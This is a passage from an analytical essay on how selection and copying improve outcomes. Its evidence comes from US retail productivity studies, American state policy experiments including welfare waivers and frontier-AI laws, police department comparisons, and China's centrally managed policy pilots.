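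If the new shop's productivity were only 80, the average would still rise by 10 points to 90, entirely because of exit. An industry can therefore improve when its worst shops close, even if their replacements are only average.

The between and exit parts together measure selection among shops that already existed, which is also what Fisher's result describes. The entry part measures what new shops added.

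### American shops from 1987 to 1997

Foster and colleagues applied this method to the retail censuses of 1987, 1992 and 1997. Each covered about 1.5 million shops with close to 20 million workers. Productivity grew by 11.4% over the decade:

| Part | Share of growth | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Within | 16% | 1.8 |
| Between | 24% | 2.7 |
| Cross | −39% | −4.5 |
| Entry | 54% | 6.2 |
| Exit | 45% | 5.1 |

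Entry and exit together account for 98% of retail productivity growth, allowing for rounding. In American manufacturing, they account for only about 30% of productivity growth over ten years, probably in part because factories are larger than shops and open and close less often. The cross part is negative because surviving shops that cut staff tended to sell more per hour, while those that took on staff tended to sell less.

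Shops that stayed open for the whole decade became only about 1% more productive. Retail productivity changed mostly because the mix of shops changed, which Levins and Lewontin call variational change.

New shops were not especially productive. Among those that opened after 1987 and were still open in 1997, 22% (weighted by hours worked) were in the least productive fifth of their industry and 21% were in the most productive fifth, close to the 20% expected by chance. Less productive shops were much more likely to close, though many productive ones closed too. By 1997, 70% of the shops in the bottom fifth in 1987 had closed, compared with 39% of those in the top fifth.

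This turnover caused a lot of disruption for productivity growth of about 1% a year. The jobs lost at shops that shrank or closed came to about 55% of average employment over the decade, mostly because of closures. New and growing shops added even more jobs, but not necessarily for the same people.

Sales per hour is also a crude measure. A warehouse store where customers fetch their own goods scores well, while a shop with knowledgeable staff may score badly even if customers prefer it. Foster and colleagues call their results exploratory for this kind of reason, though they think random errors in the data would make entry and exit look less important than they were.

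A more basic difficulty is that the five parts add up to total growth but don't show what caused it. Foster and colleagues cite the consultancy McKinsey, which found that competition from Walmart pushed other retailers to adopt its methods. Such improvements count as "within" although a new competitor caused them. The census also treats each location as a separate shop, so a chain that closes a small store and opens a large one across town adds to both exit and entry. Even if managers planned the move carefully, it would look like selection in the figures.

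### Chains and single stores

Many of the better new shops belonged to firms that already had others. Foster and colleagues compared the productivity of different groups, setting shops that survived the decade at 100 in 1987:

| Group of shops | Productivity |
|---|---|
| New shops of existing firms, 1997 | 111 |
| Surviving shops, 1997 | 101 |
| New shops of new firms, 1997 | 93 |
| Shops that closed while their firm carried on, 1987 | 89 |
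| Shops that closed along with their firm, 1987 | 75 |

New stores opened by existing firms contributed 37% of productivity growth, and new stores opened by new firms contributed 17%. Closures contributed 45%, nearly all of it from firms that disappeared, most of which had a single store. In the 2006 version of *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan single out the productivity gap between the single stores that closed and the new stores of large national chains.

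Chain expansion looks more like a few head offices copying something that already worked than like thousands of independent experiments. A chain that opens its five-hundredth store is repeating a trial it has already run 499 times. If the store design has an unnoticed flaw, all 500 stores have it, much as most American corn in 1970 had T cytoplasm, which made it vulnerable to southern corn leaf blight.

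But some single-store firms grow into national chains, and in the 1990s the chains still had to compete with one another and with independent shops. Customers decided which ways of running a shop were worth copying. Much of the useful variation among independent firms probably came before 1987, when the founders of the chains were experimenting, and the 1990s figures probably reflect mostly the spread of what they had found. Selection needs copying as well as variation, so this does not count against Alchian. But it does mean that the decade's growth is weak evidence of how many independent firms an industry needs at any one time.

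Three branches of retailing achieved fast productivity growth in different ways. In department stores, improvements within surviving stores contributed about as much as entry and exit. Among warehouse clubs and similar discount stores, surviving stores became less productive, but productivity in the branch still rose by 23% because existing firms opened more productive stores and weak firms closed. Over the first five years, the four largest firms' share of sales in this branch rose from 36% to 58%. Productivity grew fastest among mail-order houses, by 39%, and new firms contributed more to that growth than new branches of old firms. The number of mail-order firms rose from about 6,000 to 9,000, while the four largest firms' share of sales stayed at about 16%. Independent entry could therefore produce large gains in the 1990s, at least in a business where newcomers did not need a national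 network of buildings.

Chains and independent firms also corrected their mistakes differently. Foster and colleagues followed shops that opened between 1987 and 1992. Many of the weakest shops opened by new firms soon closed, but the survivors hardly improved over the next five years, so these firms got better as a group mainly by losing their worst members. Shops opened by existing firms started out better and kept improving, mainly because the chains learned how to run each new store.

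Selection also took place inside chains, which were quicker to close a bad store. The shops they closed had a productivity of 89, compared with 75 for shops whose firms closed with them. An owner with only one shop may keep it going on a low income for years, whereas a chain can move its staff and money to a better site.

New firms reduced the industry's productivity growth over each five-year period but increased it over the full ten years. More of the weak ones had closed by then, and the ten-year comparison also starts from an older, lower average. Someone who judged new firms as a group after five years might have concluded that the industry would be better off without them.

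### What happened after 1997

Smith, Blackwood and colleagues (2024), in *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade*, applied the same method to the thirty years from 1987 to 2017. Their results, in percentage points of growth per decade, are:

| Source of growth | 1987–97 | 1997–2007 | 2007–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving shops | 3.7 | 13.4 | 5.2 |
| New shops of existing firms | 8.0 | 12.6 | 3.0 |
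| New shops of new firms | 1.9 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Closed shops | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Total | 18.6 | 31.8 | 12.0 |

In the newer study, entry and exit account for 80% of growth in the first decade, compared with 98% in the older one. The two studies define retailing differently, and the newer one excludes restaurants, for example. "Virtually all" therefore overstates the share of growth due to entry and exit in the 1990s, though both studies find that they mattered most.

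After 1997, entry and exit still produced a little over half of the growth, but surviving shops became much more important. Between 1997 and 2007, surviving shops of national chains raised their productivity by 26% on average. Smith and colleagues suggest that the chains were using their accumulated experience. Growth was also fastest in this decade, so centrally run firms could evidently improve the shops they already had.

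The closure of weak shops contributed almost the same amount in all three decades, but the contribution from entry fell from 14 points in the second decade to about 2 in the third. New firms lowered the industry's productivity after 2007 because their shops were less productive than the average had been at the start of the decade. The recession that began in late 2007 is an obvious possible cause. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether fewer new shops opened or the new ones had become more like the shops already there.

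By 2017 national chains owned 31% of shops, up from 18% in 1987. Smith and colleagues describe the stores within such a chain as nearly identical, and found that differences between firms account for about 90% of the variation in productivity between shops. Counting shops therefore overstates the number of variants. Over the thirty years, productivity became more varied if every shop counts equally, but less varied if shops are weighted by hours worked. Unusual shops still existed, but they did a smaller share of the industry's work.

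In 2017, single-store firms still made up 56% of all shops and more than half of the most productive fifth, so independent shops had not all become worse. Some may serve a market too small to attract a chain, which would make them hard to copy, but others could grow into the next chain.

### The long decline in new firms

Firm entry also weakened outside retailing. New firms made up about 13% of all American firms in 1980 but about 8% by the 2010s. In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023), the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates tried to explain both this decline and the growing dominance of large firms. They used a model in which leading firms compete with followers trying to catch up to compare several possible causes. They found that the most important was a slowdown in the spread of knowledge from the leaders to other firms. When followers can't learn what the leaders know,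 they are less likely to catch up, so starting a firm becomes less attractive. The leaders also face less pressure to improve. As supporting evidence, Akcigit and Ates found that patents had become more concentrated among the firms that already held the most.

If they are right, the weak point was copying. In Alchian's account, firms imitate successful rivals, however clumsily, but they can't imitate a method they can't see. A chain can quickly copy its logistics software into every new store, while the independent shop next door never sees it. Big differences between firms are then a sign that correction has stalled. The rising productivity gaps that Smith and colleagues found among shops fit this explanation, but they would also fit others, such as the growth of unusual niche shops.

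Applications to start businesses jumped in 2020, during the pandemic, and have stayed high. Americans filed 501,609 applications in October 2026, 6% fewer than in September (Nordqvist 2026, *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups*). October was the seventh month in a row above 500,000 (Duprey 2026, *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*).

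Most of these applications will not lead to a business with employees. An application is only a request for a tax number, and the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) separately counts businesses that go on to owe payroll tax. The bureau expects 27,867 of the October applicants, or about one in 18, to do so within a year. A business without employees can still be a useful experiment, but usually a small one. The surge may therefore have added less to the variety of firms than one would expect from the headline figure, and it doesn't show that the decline in entry has ended.

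### AI and the cost of entry

AI could plausibly make it cheaper to start a business, because a founder who uses software to keep the books, build a website and answer customers' questions needs less money and fewer people. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026) covers a research note from the trading firm Citadel Securities. The note puts business applications at 5.6 million in 2025, up 24% since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, with the fastest growth in the sectors most exposed to AI.

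This is suggestive but only a correlation. The surge began more than two years before ChatGPT. The exposed sectors may also have grown because people register as freelancers when AI makes jobs in their field harder to find. Comparing what similar businesses spent to get started with and without AI would be better evidence.

AI may make new businesses more alike, though this is conjecture. Founders who ask the same few models what to sell, where to open and how much to charge may get similar answers, and they may all miss the same problem. But cheap entry also lets people try odd ideas that never justified a bank loan, including some that depend on the local knowledge Hayek described. Either effect could be larger.

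Advice can raise the average productivity of new shops while reducing the differences that selection depends on. Suppose four new shops of equal size have productivities of 60, 80, 100 and 120, which average 90. If the two worst close and the other two take over their trade, the average rises to 110. Now suppose all four owners follow the same good advice and reach 95. The average is higher at first, but closing any of the shops would not raise it, and it stays at 95 unless somebody tries something else.

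Economists could find out whether this is happening by measuring how much new shops differ from one another and whether they fail for the same reasons. The data Smith and colleagues use end in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released.

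## Policy experiments in the American states

A badly governed state does not close the way a badly run shop does. A bad state policy becomes relatively less common only if legislators repeal it or other states decline to copy it, so improvement among the fifty American states depends heavily on whether they copy what works.

The best-known argument for policy experiments in the American states comes from *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1932. An Oklahoma law of 1925 required a licence to make and sell ice, and a state commission could refuse one if existing plants already met local needs. New State Ice, a licensed company that had invested $500,000 in Oklahoma City, sued to stop a man named Liebmann from building a plant there without a licence. The majority ruled for Liebmann. Justice George Sutherland wrote that the law fostered monopoly, and that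 the state might as well stop a shoemaker from selling shoes because the town already had enough shoemakers.

Justice Louis Brandeis dissented during the Depression, which many people blamed on unrestrained competition. He did not claim to know whether they were right, and he thought the objections to controlling entry into industries were "obvious and grave". But trial and error had brought great advances in science and invention, and he wanted governments to be free to use it too. He wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory "without risk to the rest of the country".

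The Oklahoma licensing law that Brandeis defended as an experiment in his dissent in New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann (1932) would have prevented a smaller experiment, Liebmann's unlicensed ice business. When a state restricts entry to a trade, it gives up many small trials by firms in order to run one large trial of its own.

The dissent's footnotes also weaken the claim about risk. Arkansas had already passed a similar law, and legislators had introduced bills in five more states. Yet the evidence that Oklahoma's law worked was weak. Ice deliveries to rural areas had grown since 1925, but Americans everywhere were buying more ice, and nobody could tell what would have happened in Oklahoma without the law. A bad experiment can harm other states once they copy it, and they can't learn from it unless somebody can tell whether it worked.

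### Welfare waivers

States came closest to running real policy experiments in the 1980s and 1990s, when they tested new rules for Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash benefit for poor families. The federal government set most of the rules, but it could waive them for temporary pilot projects. It approved 15 waivers under President Reagan and 83 during President Clinton's first term (Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann, 2019, *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*).

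States used the waivers to try stricter work requirements, tougher penalties, time limits on benefits, and rules that let people keep more of their benefit when they found a job. Most states changed several rules at once, which made it hard to tell which change had mattered. But unlike Oklahoma's ice law, these experiments usually had a control group, because the federal government required states to keep some randomly chosen people under the old rules. Because the groups were chosen at random, a later difference between them was probably due to the new rules and not to a growing economy.

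The research organisation MDRC ran many of these evaluations. Three of them show how much the programmes differed:

| Programme | Main changes | Results compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, from 1994 | People who worked kept more of their benefit; long-term recipients had to take part in job search or training | Among single parents in cities who had long been on welfare, employment rose by 35% and earnings by 23%; poverty fell, but the programme cost more |
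| Escambia County, Florida, from 1994 | Most families could get benefits for only 24 months in any 60 | Earnings rose modestly for a while, with little lasting effect on income |
| Connecticut, from 1996 | Benefits ended after 21 months for most families, but until then people kept all of them while earning less than the poverty line | Employment rose; incomes rose at first, but the gain disappeared after families reached the limit |

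In August 1996, before these results were available, Congress replaced the old programme with one that gave each state a fixed block of money, required states to put more recipients to work, and generally limited federally funded benefits to five years in a lifetime. MDRC published its final reports on Minnesota and Florida in 2000 and on Connecticut in 2002. Congress therefore based the national time limit on the fact that many states wanted time limits, with almost no evidence of how these affected families. Each state could choose whether to adopt Minnesota's approach of making work pay.

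There was stronger evidence for the emphasis on work. MDRC had also run a randomized trial of GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme, in six counties that ran it differently. Over three years, GAIN raised single parents' earnings by 22% on average, and by 49% in Riverside County, where staff pressed people to take a job quickly. Riverside became a model for other places. But when the economists Joseph Hotz, Guido Imbens and Jacob Klerman followed the same people for nine years, Riverside's lead over counties that had put more into education and training faded. As with new shops in the retail census, the length of the follow-up affected which variant looked best.

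After 1996 states had more freedom to vary their welfare rules but less reason to keep the control groups that helped measure the effects, and some ended their evaluations. The number of families on welfare fell by more than 56% between 1994 and 2000. The new rules probably contributed, but so did a strong economy and larger tax credits for low-paid workers, and it is impossible to tell from a national total how much each mattered.

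Politics also affected which states experimented. Using data from 1978 to 2007, Bernecker and colleagues found that governors with strong electoral support were less likely to try new welfare rules than those with little. They attribute this to popular governors having more to lose if a trial fails. Governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking re-election. Elections help voters remove bad governors, but they also appear to reduce variation in policy.

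### Who pays for a failed trial

The economist Susan Rose-Ackerman raised a more general problem in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). A state that tries a new policy suffers the consequences if it fails, while other states can wait and copy it if it succeeds. Each state therefore has a reason to let others go first, which economists call free-riding.

Suppose two identical states can each run a policy trial that costs 0.3 and has an even chance of success. A successful policy is worth 1 to any state that adopts it, and copying is free.

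| | First state | Second state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first tries | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Both try | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

If both try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%, so each can expect 0.75 − 0.3, or 0.45. But once the first state is trying, the second can expect 0.50 by watching and only 0.45 by joining in. It therefore watches, and the two states together can expect 0.20 less than if both had tried. Adding identical states does not help, because each would also prefer to watch, so even fifty states would run only one trial.

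States differ, and Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, worked out what follows when a policy made for one state suits another less well. Suppose the neighbour's policy is worth 0.2 less to a state that adopts it, because it fits poorly. Watching the neighbour's trial is then worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. Running its own trial as well is also worth 0.40, because the state can use its own policy if that succeeds and fall back on the neighbour's if it doesn't. A second trial is therefore just worth running, and if both states run one, their total is 0.80. Two somewhat different states can therefore do better than two identical ones, whose total would be 0.70.

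When states are too alike, each can design its policy trial so that the result is less useful to its neighbour, which pushes the neighbour into running its own. Callander and Harstad show that a state may do this even when the policy then suits its own people less well. Both states would be better off if they agreed not to, but neither can hold the other to the agreement. Because the states chose their differences to make copying harder, an observer who sees them trying different policies might wrongly conclude that state experimentation is working well. Ideally, each state would make its trial somewhat more useful to the other.

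Their remedy is a central government that lets states experiment and later imposes one policy on all of them. States then compete to have their own policy chosen, which can encourage them to run trials and to design policies that other states would accept. But some states end up with a policy that suits them badly. The remedy also works less well when trials are likely to succeed, because a state may have to abandon its own successful policy.

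A central government can also run the experiments itself, as China's does with its policy pilots. In *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, Cai and Treisman (2007) argue that elections tend to produce too little experimentation when states decide and too much when a national government does. Candidates for national office need to please only a majority, so they may be willing to risk failed policies in everyone else's districts.

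States clearly experiment more than these models would predict from free-riding alone. Governors may want credit for a success, or a problem may be too urgent to wait. The terms of the welfare waivers also partly countered free-riding, because the federal government shared the cost of the evaluations and required states to produce results that others could use.

### Do states copy what works?

Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, looked for copying among states in the Children's Health Insurance Program, which gives states federal money to insure children and lets them decide many of the details. Volden paired each of the fifty states, as a possible copier, with every other state, as a possible model, which makes 2,450 pairs a year. According to Gilardi and Füglister (2008), in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*, Volden recorded whether the first state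 in each pair had changed its programme to be more like the second's, in such matters as eligibility, coverage and whether families had to pay part of the bill.

Between 1998 and 2001, states were more likely to move towards successful programmes than failing ones. They also tended to copy states with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbours. But evidence of success influenced them more when a change would cut costs than when it would raise them.

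The method can mistake an independent decision for copying. If thirty states already charge families a fee and another state introduces one purely because its own budget is short, the method would count it as moving towards all thirty. Boehmke (2009), in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?*, showed that this can severely exaggerate how much states copy one another. The comparison between successful and failing models is probably less affected, unless the successful states also tended to act first.

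Children's health insurance is only one programme. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, they asked whether the states most like it had adopted it more often than chance would predict. They scored the answer from −1 to +1 and measured likeness in four ways. The coefficients show how well each score predicted what the state would do next:

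| Likeness to earlier adopters | Earlier decade | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.36 (1970s) | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.23 (1980s) | 0.20 |
| Presidential vote | 0.10 (1970s) | 0.48 |
| Same party in full control of the state government | no consistent effect before 2000 | 0.64 |

A coefficient of 0.64 means that raising the score from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of adoption by about 1.9. For a state with a 5% chance of adopting a policy in a given year, which was about the average in recent years, the chance rises to about 9%.

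The coefficient on party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55 when DellaVigna and Kim accounted for voters' opinions and migration between states, which suggests that party control does not simply reflect what voters want. They also looked at states where one party had just gained control of the governorship and both houses of the legislature. Since 1990, such a change has raised the yearly chance of adopting a policy that fits the party's leanings by about 2 percentage points, relative to policies of the opposite leaning. Between 1950 and 1989, it made no measurable difference.

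Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people, shows the change most clearly. When it began in 1966, 26 states joined within a year and nearly all within four, and their politics did not predict which joined first. The Affordable Care Act later offered states money to extend Medicaid to more adults, covering the whole cost for the newly eligible until 2016 and 90% after that. States still divided by party over whether to accept, even though a larger share of people in Republican states stood to benefit.

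This is a problem for the laboratory argument, though it doesn't prove that states ignore results. DellaVigna and Kim could not measure how well most of the 602 policies worked. Among a smaller group that economists had evaluated, party politics had come to matter more in the spread of both effective and ineffective policies. Volden's data end in 2001, just as party control was becoming important, so states may have learned from success more in the 1990s than they do now.

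Fifty legislatures can also produce far fewer than fifty independent versions of a policy. If states controlled by one party take their laws from the same lobbyists or the same organisation's model bills, a drafting error can spread to all of them. When only one party's states adopt a policy, its effects are also harder to measure, because those states differ from the rest in other ways. Two large groups of states with different policies are still much better than a single policy everywhere, because if one party favours a bad policy, about half the country will remain as a comparison.

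### Small and large police departments

Variation also exists within states, whose cities, counties and special districts often overlap. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren called such an arrangement polycentric in 1961, meaning that it has many formally independent centres of decision-making. Reformers at the time often saw it as wasteful and wanted to merge small local governments into large ones.

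The political scientist Elinor Ostrom tested this view by studying police departments. In *Do We Really Want to Consolidate Urban Police Forces?* (1973), Ostrom, Roger Parks and Gordon Whitaker compared three Indianapolis suburbs that had their own small police departments with three similar, adjacent neighbourhoods served by the large city department. They surveyed residents about crimes they had suffered, how quickly the police came and how good the service was. The small departments generally did better. Ostrom and Whitaker then compared two poor, mostly Black villages near Chicago with similar neighbourhoods in the city. The villages' police did about as well or better, although Chicago spent many times as much.

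The researchers chose similar places, but they could not assign residents to police departments at random, and people who live in a small independent suburb may differ in ways a survey misses. Ostrom's group later studied 80 metropolitan areas and found that small and medium-sized departments did well at patrol and other direct services, while larger organisations had an advantage in crime laboratories and radio communication. Many small departments could therefore keep their own patrols and share a laboratory.

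That division of labour makes financial sense, but a laboratory that mishandles evidence can spoil cases in every department that uses it. Ostrom's comparisons measured how well departments performed at the time, which does not show whether they copied one another's successes. The comparisons are strong evidence against merging departments merely to make them larger, but weaker evidence that a patchwork of governments corrects its own errors.

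### State laws on frontier AI

States are now trying different rules for the companies that develop the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main differences:

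| Law | Distinctive requirements |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and reports within 72 hours, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent audits of large developers every year, starting in 2028 |

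The laws have spread much as recent research would predict. Democrats control the government of all three states. New York's governor also had the RAISE Act revised to be closer to California's law before anyone knew how well that law worked. The bills that followed Oklahoma's ice law were a similar case.

Officials could still learn from the differences between the states' rules. If a developer has to report the same incident to New York within three days and to California within fifteen, officials can compare the two reports to see whether the earlier one was accurate enough to act on. The Illinois audits could show whether companies follow the safety frameworks they publish, and what it costs to check.

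Learning whether a law makes AI safer will be much harder. Minnesota could compare welfare families under its rules with a control group under different ones. A large AI developer sells the same model in every state and will probably follow the strictest rule everywhere, because running separate safety programmes would be awkward and expensive. Three laws may then produce one pattern of behaviour, with no untreated group for comparison. Illinois would also pay to enforce its audits while other states shared any benefit, which is the free-rider problem again.

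A state also cannot try a lax rule without putting other states at risk, because a dangerous model could do harm far from where its developer is based. That is a good reason for a national rule. The federal government can also draw on classified intelligence and technical staff that few states could match, and companies would have one set of duties to meet. There is also a democratic argument that if developers follow California's rules everywhere, California's legislators in effect make policy for people in Ohio, who cannot vote them out.

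How much variation a national rule would remove depends on its form. A federal minimum that states may exceed would let them keep trying stricter policies. A rule that overrides state laws would put every developer under the same requirements, including any mistakes in them, and nobody would find out whether a stricter state had been right. When Callander and Harstad argue for eventual uniformity, they assume that the central government chooses among policies after the states have tried them. If the central government replaced the state laws with no substantive rule, states could not compete to have their policies chosen.

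Attempts to override state AI laws have so far had limited success in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state's statute. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. None had become law. If Congress decides to impose a single rule, waiting until at least the first Illinois audits in 2028 would give it some results on which to base its choice. It had no such results on time limits when it rewrote welfare law in 1996.

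## Policy pilots run by China's central government

Chinese local governments are less free than American states to ignore a policy that succeeded elsewhere, because the central government can order the whole country to adopt something that worked in a few places. Since about 1980 China has combined local variation with central selection on a very large scale. Local officials try policies, and Beijing decides which to spread and which to stop. *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (Heilmann 2008) calls this "experimentation under hierarchy".

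### From one county to the whole country

In Heilmann's account, a successful policy usually goes through four stages:

1. A local government tries something new. Its officials may have an urgent problem to solve or may hope for promotion, according to *Institutionalized trial and error*, an article on Chinese policymaking.
2. A ministry in Beijing takes an interest, publishes guidelines and approves a few official pilot sites, each of which writes its own detailed plan.
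3. The ministry adds more sites, often in several waves, and holds up the best ones as models.
4. The central government makes the policy national.

Chinese officials call this going "from point to surface". A disappointing pilot usually just stops spreading, and ministries formally cancel very few.

The best-known example is household farming. In the 1970s Chinese villages farmed collectively, so a family that worked harder earned little extra. *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* (Chen, Li and Zhu, 2025) traces the shift to household farming through county chronicles, which record 1.8 million local events between 1976 and 2005. In 1978 the Communist Party banned villages from contracting land to households. Some villages did so anyway in Anhui and Sichuan, two provinces that had suffered badly in the Great Leap Forward famine. Provincial leaders saw that household farming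 raised output and let the villages continue. In 1980 Beijing allowed it in poor and remote areas, and wherever it was already working. In 1982 it became national policy. Families could lease land, make their own production decisions, and keep whatever was left after meeting the state's quota.

About 14% of rural households farmed this way in 1980, 45% in 1981, 80% in 1982 and more than 98% in 1984. Farm productivity grew by 5.6% a year between 1978 and 1984, which earlier studies attribute to the stronger incentive to work.

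Chen and colleagues think Heilmann gives Beijing too much credit. About 10% of counties had some household farming in 1978, while it was still banned, and nearly 70% had some by 1980. Full approval in 1982 made little difference to how fast it spread between counties. By contrast, a tax reform that Beijing designed itself does not appear in the chronicles before the official pilots of 1992, but nearly half of all counties had recorded it by 1994. Chen and colleagues also found that reforms from below tended to start in counties that were far from a railway and that top leaders had seldom visited. Local variation seems to have depended partly on Beijing not watching closely. Beijing contributed to household farming mainly by tolerating it and then making it legal everywhere.

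### Why regions can run small trials

The Soviet Union's central government also wanted to reform farming, but it did not start with a few counties. *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations* (Qian, Roland and Xu, 2005) attributes the difference to how the Chinese and Soviet economies were organized.

A reform usually changes several activities that have to fit together. A farm that switches from grain to vegetables, for example, also needs different storage and transport. Chinese regions were fairly self-contained, so a county government could adjust all of these itself. In the Soviet Union, a separate ministry ran each activity for the whole country. Changing grain production involved at least seven ministries, and switching to vegetables involved two more. Only the central planners could coordinate the changes, and they had to rely on the ministries' reports.

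The simplest version of the model has two regions and two activities. Suppose each region earns 1 a year, and income a year from now is worth 90% as much as income today. Without reform, the two regions' present and future earnings are worth 20 in total. A proposed reform has a 20% chance of being a good idea. If it succeeds, it permanently doubles a region's earnings. If it fails, the region earns nothing that year and then goes back to the old way. Preparing the reform region by region costs 2 in each, whereas ministries prepare it once for both regions at a cost of 2. But the planners need correct reports from two ministries, and each report is correct only 90% of the time. That lowers the chance of success to 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 16.2%.

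| | Value if it succeeds | Value if it fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | – | – | 20.0 |
| Regions: one first, the other a year later if it works | 35.2 | 17.0 | 20.6 |
| Regions: both at once | 36.0 | 14.0 | 18.4 |
| Ministries: both regions at once | 38.0 | 16.0 | 19.6 |

Only the trial in one region is better than doing nothing, because a failure there loses 3 instead of 6. The economy run by ministries would leave things as they are. Ministries do better than regions when a reform is very likely to work. With a 90% chance that the idea is good and reports that are correct 99% of the time, ministries can expect 35.4, compared with at most 33.8 for regions.

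A ministry could start by changing only its own activity. Planners would then have to match the new activity to the other ministry's old one, and match them again when the second ministry changed. Qian and colleagues show that this is always worse than changing everything at once. Two ministries could also run a joint trial in one region, which in the model is sometimes better than a full-scale change. Qian and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because planners would have to manage the trial and the ordinary economy at the same time. The claim that ministries have to change everything at once therefore depends partly on an assumption about how much planners can handle.

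The history of China and the Soviet Union fits the model, but it is a weak test because the two countries differed in so many other ways. In 1989 the Soviet leadership launched a nationwide farm reform, with land leases of up to 50 years. The Soviet system did better in steel, where Qian and colleagues think improvements were more predictable. Soviet steel output rose from 14.5 million tons to 102 million in the twenty years after 1947, while Chinese output rose from 13.3 million to 61.6 million in the twenty years after 1969.

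### Favourable sites and extra effort

Small trials are useful only if their results are reliable. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) collected 19,812 government documents and identified 633 policy pilots that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. About 54% of the completed pilots led to national policies.

The pilot sites were not representative of the country, although the National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates many of the pilots, says they should be fairly representative. In 80.7% of the pilots, the chosen places had a higher income per person beforehand than the places left out, compared with roughly half under balanced selection. The difference was statistically significant in 50.5% of pilots, compared with about 10% expected by chance alone.

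Wang and Yang found that the simpler pilots were slightly more skewed towards rich places, which suggests that the bias isn't explained by rich places being better at running complicated trials. Careers explain more of it. Local leaders who took part in a successful pilot were 22.3% more likely to be promoted, and those who took part in a failed one gained nothing. Leaders with better prospects of promotion joined more pilots. When an official who had worked in a province became a minister, the ministry assigned that province 28.8% more pilots. Wang and Yang estimate that these political motives account for nearly half of the bias.

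Local officials also tried harder during a pilot. Each additional pilot raised a county's spending in the relevant area, such as farming or infrastructure, by about 5%. Counties outside the pilot did not increase their spending in the same way when the policy became national.

The central government could have allowed for all this when it judged the results. To find out whether it did, Wang and Yang looked at chance events unrelated to the quality of the policy. Some pilot counties received unexpected income from land sales, which Wang and Yang predicted from the local terrain and national interest rates. When a county's land income doubled in this way, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. When a pilot city got a new leader whose career incentives were one standard deviation stronger, the chance rose by 7.1 points. The final version of the study, Wang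 and Yang (2025), concludes that the central government is "not fully sophisticated" in interpreting its experiments.

The policies' average effect on local economic growth was also 74% smaller in the rest of the country than at the pilot sites. Some of that drop would occur even with unbiased trials, because a policy is more likely to be adopted if its trial went well by luck. But places that resembled the pilot sites, in wealth or in their leaders' ambitions, benefited more than others, which luck alone would not explain.

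### How a harmful policy passes its trial

Suppose 30% of counties are rich and 70% are poor. A new policy raises income by 3% in rich counties and lowers it by 2% in poor ones. Nationally the average effect is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2, or −0.5%, so the country would be better off without it.

The ministry tries the policy in eight rich counties and two poor ones. The average effect across the ten counties is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2, or +2%. Local officials also spend extra money, which adds another percentage point in every pilot county. The ministry therefore sees a gain of 3% and extends the policy nationwide, and average income falls by 0.5%.

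Now suppose that a second policy would raise income by 1% everywhere, and that the ministry tests it in typical counties whose officials make no special effort. The trial shows a gain of 1%. If the ministry selects the policy with the better trial result, it will keep the harmful policy and drop the good one. More pilots of the same kind would not help, because they would all be wrong in the same direction.

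The ministry could correct the mistake if it looked at rich and poor counties separately. It would see a gain of 4% in the rich ones and a loss of 1% in the poor ones. Weighting each group by its true share of the country would lower the estimate to +0.5%, and subtracting the percentage point due to extra effort would give the right answer, −0.5%. The ministry would need some understanding of how the trial went wrong, but not of why the policy hurts poor counties.

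A real reform resembled this example. From the early 2000s, some provinces began to manage their counties' finances directly instead of through the cities in between. The first pilot counties were much richer than the others, and the reform helped them. Later waves included many poorer counties, where growth got worse. Wang and Yang project that the average effect across the country would have been about zero. More than 1,200 counties took part before the pilot ended in 2015, and the reform never became national policy. Whatever the reason for that decision, the bad results appeared only because the pilot had spread to poorer counties.

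### What Beijing added, and what it cost

Local governments would not have copied all the best policies on their own. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million documents from the past two decades. They found that officials competing for the same promotions avoided copying each other, since this would make a rival look good. These rivals often had the most to learn from one another, because they ran places with similar economies. Once Beijing had endorsed a policy, officials could adopt it without giving a rival the credit. Free-riding was less of a problem in China than among American states, because Chinese officials had a reason to volunteer for trials.

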